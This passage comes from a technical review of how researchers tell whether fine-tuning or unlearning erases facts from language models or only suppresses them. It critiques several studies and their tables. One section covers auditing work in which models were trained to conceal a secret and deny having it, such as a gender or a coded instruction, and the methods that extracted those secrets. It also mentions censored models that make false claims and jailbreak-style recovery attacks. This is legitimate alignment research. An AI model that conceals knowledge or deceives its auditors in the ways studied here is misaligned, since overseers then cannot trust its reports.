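Retraining on other material further reduces the risk of teaching the model the answers. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on a series of eight tasks, its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded as it learned later ones. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that retraining raised scores on forgotten material even when the retraining text had little to do with it. Closely related text raised scores more, which could be because it undid more of the suppression or because it contained hints.

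*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that sentence structure causes much of this recovery. Further training on text with the same structure as the forgotten facts may bring them back, even if the text doesn't mention them. The paper uses a model retrained without the forgotten material as a control, since that model should not recover the material after the same further training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies this control to a simpler kind of model that stores facts as relations between lists of numbers.

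Recovery could also occur because unlearning is so fragile that any disturbance undoes it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tested this by comparing the weight changes from unlearning with those from later training on unrelated data. The later changes consistently ran along the same line as the earlier ones, so random drift did not explain the recovery well.

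Palit and colleagues recovered old facts in OLMo 2 1B by removing a single direction from each weight update. As a similar control, they removed a random direction of the same size, which had no effect. Removing the effective direction partly undoes the fine-tuning, and undoing all of it would restore the original model, so they compared edited and unedited models with equal accuracy on the new facts. Once the models had learned some of the new facts, the edited ones recalled more old facts than the unedited ones.

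Retraining can also succeed where prompting fails. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), relearning restored the performance of an unlearned version of Yi-6B, but four other recovery methods, including prompts and jailbreaks, did not. Failed prompting is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a fact, unless the relearning itself supplied the answers.

### Secrets planted by researchers

Auditing studies avoid the question of whether a model has the knowledge by putting it there. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three types of model to use a piece of information but deny having it:

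- One type gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it.
- Another followed a coded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction was.
- The third tailored its advice to users of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender.

The researchers first checked that training had worked. On tasks that required the secret, the trained models did about as well as the original models with the secret in their prompts. Without it, the original models performed at or near chance. The researchers then used a smaller model as an auditor to guess the secret from the trained model's responses and, in some tests, its hidden states.

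The best methods gave the model the opening words of a message to complete. With them, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for both the coded instruction and the user's gender. These results differ as evidence of stored knowledge. The coded instruction was already in the prompt, and the original model could partly decode it. The gender was not in the prompt, so the model had to draw on its training, although an auditor guessing at random would be right half the time.

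Nearly every method failed to extract the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed that English token. The success rate rose notably when they asked for the word in another language. Someone who checks only the English word's rank could therefore mistake a suppressed answer for a forgotten one.

Information from the hidden states helped the auditor in most settings. The same kind of information from the original model mostly did not, so the auditor's improvement came from the planted secret. But an earlier draft of the study overestimated how well these methods worked on the secret word, because training only on conversations about the secret had biased the model's hidden states toward it. The researchers corrected this by mixing unrelated conversations into the training data.

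The hidden states were less useful when someone asked for the secret directly, because a model can refuse without retrieving the secret.

Success also depends on how researchers train the model to conceal its secret. *AuditBench* (2026) tests whether an automated investigator can identify a model's hidden behaviour, rather than a hidden fact, in ten guesses. The investigator's average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest.

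### Facts that developers trained models to withhold

Planted secrets may not resemble knowledge that ordinary training has suppressed. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. When asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, these models often refuse to answer or make false claims, but they sometimes answer correctly.

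The researchers wrote 960 questions with the help of another model and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, reserving 90 for the test. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from GPT-4.1 mini, which also provided an upper bound on performance. Each fact had to appear in at least three of that model's 20 responses and pass a check by a different model.

Three methods increased truthful answers most reliably: removing the usual chat format, adding correctly answered questions on other subjects to the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on general examples of honesty. The last two are good tests of suppression because neither supplied facts about the censored subjects. Some prompts without the chat format, however, described the usual reply as the officially approved one, which hints at what a different answer would contain. No method eliminated false answers.

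Turning on reasoning did not significantly change the models' honesty, although it greatly improved recall in the WikiProfile study. Reasoning may help a model recall facts without making it more likely to state facts it was trained to withhold. The two studies used different models and questions, so this explanation is untested.

Casademunt and colleagues deliberately favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, so their results are weaker evidence about facts that a model never gives. Their explanation that developers trained the models to censor is plausible, but some false claims could also come from pretraining text. Asking the corresponding base models the same questions would help distinguish these causes.

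## What real loss of knowledge looks like

A fine-tuned model has lost a fact if the base model knew it and the fine-tuned model now does no better on it than a model that never saw it. *The Alignment Paradox* seems to describe such a loss, but its tables do not show that the models had ever known the answers they missed. Alignment made the models much surer of their answers, both right and wrong, and they answered fewer factual questions correctly. In many of their most confident errors, the correct answer ranked far down the list.

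### Whether accuracy fell

The researchers compared five pairs of base and aligned models on 22,267 questions. The questions came from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, and TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The models used greedy decoding, and an answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95:

$$\bar p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

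In the main comparison, accuracy fell in every pair, by 7.6 to 10.7 percentage points. Confident errors increased 10- to 35-fold. Two reviewers checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 493 were factual mistakes.

An appendix reports the results for each dataset separately, and accuracy rises in every pair. The table shows both versions of the results for the five pairs in the main comparison. The last column combines the two datasets, weighted by size.

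| Model | Confident errors, main comparison | Accuracy, main comparison | Accuracy, from the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 52.3% → 41.6% | 35.8% → 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 55.3% → 45.6% | 39.3% → 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 45.9% → 37.9% | 41.2% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 51.0% → 43.4% | 47.1% → 56.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 57.7% → 47.6% | not included |

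Different prompts are the most likely reason for the conflicting results. For Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B, the appendix reports exactly the same numbers of confident errors as a separate test that gave the base models two worked examples and the aligned models their usual chat format. If changing the prompt can turn a ten-point loss into a ten-point gain, the drop in the main comparison is weak evidence that alignment erased facts.

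The rise in confident errors is a more reliable finding because it appears in both versions. Confident correct answers also became more common. In the main comparison, the number Mistral 7B gave rose from 2,378 to 4,133, while the share of its confident answers that were wrong grew from about 4% to 25%.

### How much of the confidence comes from the weights

The researchers tested prompt formats to separate the effect of the chat format from the effect of training. They asked the aligned models the same questions again without chat markers and counted the confident errors.

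| Model | Base model, worked examples | Aligned model, chat format | Aligned model, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The researchers conclude that changes to the weights explain most of the increase, but for Qwen and Llama the chat format appears to explain more. The remaining increase is hard to interpret because the prompts listed for the first and last conditions differ, although the researchers describe them as identical. The base models received an instruction and two worked examples, while the aligned models received only the question.

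Comparing successive training stages provides better evidence that training itself matters. The researchers tested four versions of Llama 3.1 8B from Tülu 3, an open project that released its intermediate models. The answers had similar lengths at every stage, so length could not explain the change in confidence. The logit margin in the table is the top-ranked token's logit minus the second-ranked token's, measured at the first token of the answer.

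| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 1.26 |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 1.47 |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 1.78 |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 2.02 |

Every stage increased the margin and the number of confident answers, both correct and wrong. Wrong answers made up about 4% of the base model's confident answers and 13% of the final model's.

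The researchers also used the logit lens to find where in the network the margin grows. In Mistral 7B's confident answers, it stayed near zero through the first 26 of 32 layers, then rose above 4 within about three layers. A large final margin is expected because they selected these answers for high final probability. Even if only two tokens shared all the probability, the leader would need a margin of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, to reach the 95% threshold. The margin also grew late in confident correct answers and in the base model's few confident errors. Late growth therefore seems to occur in confident answers generally, and alignment made such answers more common.

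### Why DPO keeps widening the margin

DPO has no point at which it considers a preferred reply sufficiently preferred. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) \qquad\qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. $\Delta$ measures how much further training has separated the two replies. Its gradient is

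$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so each step pushes the replies further apart, but the push weakens quickly. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when $\beta\Delta$ reaches 2 and 0.02 when it reaches 4. If $\Delta$ could move freely, it would grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Once the replies were well separated, raising $\beta\Delta$ by another 1 would take about 1.7 times as many steps as all the training before it.

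*The Alignment Paradox* argues from this gradient that DPO drives the logit margin on factual questions toward infinity. The gradient alone does not establish this, because $\Delta$ compares two whole replies to a training prompt, while the logit margin compares the two leading tokens on a question that DPO never used. The link between them depends on shared weights, and Razin and colleagues found that shared weights can also make a preferred reply less likely while $\Delta$ grows. The argument also assumes that the model does not know the fact in question, so at most it explains how a model becomes confident about something it never knew, rather than how it loses knowledge.

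To test the idea, the researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct with DPO on 3,000 general preference pairs, passing through them ten times. They compared ordinary DPO with a version that puts a ceiling on $\beta\Delta$:

$$L_{\text{cap}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\,M_{\max})\bigr) \qquad\qquad M_{\max} = 3.8\,\exp\left(-\frac{H}{\ln|V|}\right)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the frozen model's first-token predictions and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, so the ceiling is lower when the frozen model is less certain. A pair that reaches its ceiling no longer affects the weights.

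| Training | Logit margin | Confident errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1 pass | 3.61 | 1,630 | 47.6% |
| DPO, 8 passes | 4.38 | 2,409 | 43.8% |
| DPO, 10 passes | 4.51 | 2,137 | 42.9% |
| Capped DPO, 10 passes | 3.77 | 1,480 | 47.6% |

This is the preprint's best evidence that preference training can make a model lose correct answers. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points as training continued, and the cap prevented the drop. The explanation is incomplete, because confident errors fell between the eighth and tenth passes while the margin kept growing. In Qwen3-8B, the margin showed no runaway growth and the cap made little difference.

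The lost answers may still have been in the model. Linear probes trained to tell confident correct answers from confident errors scored about the same at layer 24 for the base model (0.781) and after ten passes of DPO (0.786), where 0.5 is random guessing. But these probes only predict whether an answer is correct, so their scores do not show that the model still held the particular facts it now got wrong.

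### Where the correct answers ranked

The preprint calls the correct tokens in confident errors "suppressed". Its main evidence is that the correct token ranked first in only 3.8% of the aligned model's confident errors, compared with 94.4% of its confident correct answers, and below 50th in over 35% of the errors.

The difference between 3.8% and 94.4% is nearly inevitable. Because the models used greedy decoding, the correct first token can rank first in a wrong answer only when the wrong and correct answers start with the same token, as with two people called John. Almost any set of errors would produce a low figure, regardless of how training had affected the correct answer.

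The base model's figure on its own confident errors was 4.1% (four of 97). If alignment had pushed correct answers down in these cases, the two figures should differ. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because the two models made their errors on different questions and so few of the base model's answers qualified.

The full distribution of ranks is more informative. The table gives the rank of the correct answer's first token in 500 confident errors from each aligned model. Where an answer has several spellings, the table uses the best-ranked one.

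| Model and dataset | Errors | In the top 5 | In the top 100 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 320 | 20.9% | 65.3% | 42 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 180 | 46.1% | 91.7% | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 310 | 28.1% | 81.0% | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 190 | 55.8% | 93.7% | 5 |

Correct answers to quiz questions usually ranked near the top, while correct answers to questions about obscure subjects often ranked much lower. The appendix attributes the low ranks on PopQA to gaps in the models' knowledge, which contradicts the word "suppressed" in the main text. If the base model had the same gaps, alignment neither suppressed these answers nor erased them.

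The researchers divide the ranks by dataset, but not by whether the base model had answered the question correctly, so the table mixes questions whose answers the model may have lost during alignment with questions the base model also got wrong. Comparing these two groups could decide between the explanations.

The probes also do not show that the knowledge was lost. They separated right answers from wrong ones and did not look for the correct token, yet the main text cites them as confirmation that the hidden states do not retain it. The appendix draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same results, that DPO does not destroy factual representations.

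In an example much like the report's question about Washington, Qwen3-8B was asked for the capital of Saskatchewan and answered "Saskatoon", the province's largest city, with 98.7% confidence. Under the logit lens, the correct answer, Regina, ranked second at layer 16 but 14th just before the final layer. This drop looks like late suppression, but we would need the base model's ranks for the same question to tell whether alignment caused it.

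Correct answers were hard to recover even when they ranked highly. When the correct token ranked second to fifth, its logit was typically about five below the top token's, which made it more than 100 times less likely. The researchers also sampled ten new answers to each of 1,000 questions that had produced confident errors. At a temperature of 0.7, Mistral gave the correct answer in about 7% of attempts, and Qwen in about 6%.

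Confident errors can also persist when the model has the information it needs. When Mistral 7B was given a passage or database entry containing the answer to each question it had confidently got wrong, it still answered roughly three in ten incorrectly.

### Training on facts the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model's factual answers worse. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge from Token and Parameter Levels*, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models to answer factual questions from memory. Models trained on 1,920 examples performed up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. Undoing part of the weight change could improve the results, which suggests that some of the missing knowledge was still in the models.

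Such damage may occur because training examples often contain facts the base model has not learned. Imitating these examples trains the model to state things it cannot recall, and it may then guess when the correct response is "I don't know". Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Stick to What You Know* by removing those facts from the training data.

The researchers started with 3,468 conversations written by volunteers and split each reply into individual claims. For every claim that required knowledge, another model wrote five questions, and the base model, Qwen3-4B, answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced an answer that supported it and no more than two produced an answer that contradicted it. By this test, the base model knew 79.4% of the claims. The researchers rewrote the replies to leave out the claims that failed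 the test, or replaced a reply with a refusal if too little remained.

They then trained one model on the original replies and another on the rewritten ones. Both wrote about 500 varied subjects and 500 people, and a fact-checking system compared the models' claims with outside sources.

| Test | Training replies | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied subjects | Original | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
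| Varied subjects | Rewritten | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Biographies | Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The rewritten data made the model more accurate when it answered, though Becker and colleagues acknowledge that it gained accuracy partly by answering less. In the biographies, the number of supported claims fell by about half, while unsupported claims fell by almost four fifths, from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. They found that nearly all the refusals concerned subjects on which the ordinary model had made things up, although the cautious model also refused to write about some well-known subjects.

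The experiment shows why neither false claims nor a drop in correct answers is enough to establish that a model has lost knowledge. The model trained on the original replies made thousands more false claims, but it may have been guessing about subjects that the base model never knew. The other model gave half as many correct biographical facts, though it may still have known some of the missing ones and learned to withhold them. Both models started from the same weights and trained on versions of the same conversations, so a count of correct answers could easily make it seem that the more cautious model had lost more knowledge.

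A method called FLAME replaces the training replies with the base model's own output, on the assumption that this output contains only what the model knows. The share of supported claims was slightly lower than with the original replies, at 73.0% for varied subjects and 34.0% for biographies. Base models also make things up, so training on their output can reinforce false claims.

### What a model that never saw the facts would score

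Researchers can use deliberate unlearning to calibrate these measurements, because they can build a model that certainly lacks the facts. TOFU, a common unlearning benchmark, contains questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Researchers train one model on all the authors and a reference model on all except those the first model will later have to forget.

Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, measured how much probability such models give to informative tokens, the ones that carry the answer. In a sentence about an author's favourite genre, these are the name of the genre. In the test on Llama 3.2 1B where the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, the trained model gave informative tokens an average probability of 0.957, while the never-trained reference model still gave them 0.415.

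A model that was never trained on facts about the authors can still score 0.415, because the measurement gives it all the earlier words of the correct answer when it predicts each token. After "her father was an Optomet", for example, predicting "rist" requires no information about the family. In a hypothetical two-token answer, probabilities of 0.02 for the first token and 0.81 for the second would average 0.415, although the model would almost never produce the answer unaided.

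Subtracting this floor can greatly change the result. If $p$ is a model's score, the share of the learned advantage that remains is

$$r = \frac{p - p_{\text{never}}}{p_{\text{trained}} - p_{\text{never}}}$$

A fine-tuned model that scores 0.6 has kept only 34% of the original model's score above the floor set by the reference model. Without the reference model, a researcher might divide 0.6 by the original 0.957, get 63%, and conclude that most of the knowledge had survived.

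Koh and colleagues compared several unlearning methods with this floor. The simplest, gradient ascent, penalises every token in the answers to be forgotten. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses a penalty that weakens as the answer becomes less likely. WGA concentrates the penalty on tokens the model predicts with high confidence. The researchers' own method, ETW, concentrates it where the model's predictions are spread over many tokens. In an answer of $n$ tokens, it gives token $i$ the weight

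$$\omega_i = \frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of the prediction at that position. A predictable word such as "the" receives little weight and a name receives more. All the methods also trained on the remaining authors to preserve what the model knew about them. The columns in the table show the share of authors that the model had to forget.

| Model | 10% | 5% | 1% |
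|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Never trained on them | 0.415 | 0.384 | 0.399 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.578 | 0.309 | 0.339 |
| NPO | 0.568 | 0.526 | 0.561 |
| WGA | 0.422 | 0.499 | 0.489 |
| ETW | 0.415 | 0.365 | 0.418 |

ETW came closest to the never-trained reference model overall. A matching average doesn't prove that the facts are gone, since some answers may be well above their floor and others well below it. The researchers therefore also used the benchmark's statistical test, which checks whether the unlearned and never-trained models' outputs have the same distribution. When the models had to forget 10% of the authors, WGA nearly matched the average but failed this test, with a p-value of about 0.005. NPO passed with a p-value of about 0.09, although its average was well above the floor. ETW passed with a p-value of about 0.32.

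Passing the test means only that it found no difference between the model and a reference model that was never trained on the facts. Most methods passed when the model had to forget just two authors, partly because this was an easier task. A model can also match the reference model's outputs but still relearn the facts unusually quickly, which neither measurement would detect.

### When a low rank gives the answer away

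A penalty can push an answer below the level it would have in a model that never knew it, as gradient ascent did when the model had to forget 5% or 1% of the authors. An unusually low rank suggests that the model still has information about the answer, because a model with none would not be expected to rank it that low. On a multiple-choice test, a model with zero accuracy could even have complete knowledge, because a correct option that always came last would be easy to pick out.

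*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* tests for real loss of knowledge in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. The researchers taught it about fictional people with photographs and then trained it to forget some of them. For each of 120 multiple-choice questions about these people, they ranked the four options by the model's scores, without allowing it to refuse.

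| Rank of the correct option | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 19 | 30 |
| 2 | 31 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 | 11 | 36 | 30 |
| 4 | 1 | 29 | 30 |

The correct option did not collect at the bottom after unlearning. Always choosing the least likely option would have been right 24% of the time, and the best single rank would have given only 30%. The amount of information in the rankings tells a similar story. If $p_r$ is the share of correct options at rank $r$, the ranking reveals about

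$$I = \log_2 4 + \sum_{r=1}^{4} p_r\log_2 p_r$$

bits about the answer to each question. That comes to 0.71 bits before unlearning and 0.04 afterward, out of a possible 2. Random rankings of 120 questions would give about 0.02 on average.

The correct option came first in 19 cases, fewer than the 30 expected. A count this low would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The order of the options seems to explain most of the shortfall. When the researchers moved every option through all four positions, accuracy averaged 27.7%, slightly above chance. A rank below chance therefore can't count as evidence of hidden knowledge without this control.

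Part of the method's design helps it avoid overshooting. It penalises only the words that carry the answer, and the strength of the push is

$$2\,\sigma(\beta\rho) \qquad\qquad \rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than in the original model. With the researchers' setting of $\beta = 0.4$, it falls to about 0.04 when $\rho$ reaches −10, whereas plain gradient ascent has no such limit.

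However, the penalty alone had surprisingly little effect on the multiple-choice test. Without the part of the method that trains the model to admit ignorance, the model still chose the correct option 58% of the time, compared with 64% before unlearning. The full method reduced this to 16%. Making an answer less likely in ordinary text evidently need not make the model much worse at picking it from four options.

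The researchers pushed the original model toward refusal in two ways, by instructing it to reply "I don't know" and by shifting its hidden states. Ordinary accuracy fell to zero both times. When the researchers ranked the four options, the correct one still came first in 43% and 46% of cases, compared with 64% without the instruction. The weights had not changed, so accuracy even on this more sensitive forced-choice test can fall by about 20 points without any forgetting.

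The researchers also tried to recover the forgotten answers by rephrasing the questions, adding a jailbreak, or starting the model's reply with "The correct answer is:". With that opening, the model answered only 2 of 120 questions correctly (1.67%), which they interpret as successful resistance. That could be right if the model refused most of the time. But if it always chose one of the four options, guessing would have given about 30 correct answers, and a score of two would mean that the model was avoiding the correct answer. Accuracy alone does not show which happened. None of these attacks changed the weights, so they also do not show whether brief retraining would bring the answers back.

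Open questions have no fixed chance level like the 25% for a four-option multiple-choice question, so the chance level has to come from the never-trained reference model. Suppose that model gives "Olympia", "Tacoma" and "Spokane" a probability of about 5% each as the capital of Washington. If a fine-tuned model gives Tacoma and Spokane 5% but Olympia 0.001%, comparing the two models reveals which city the training targeted.
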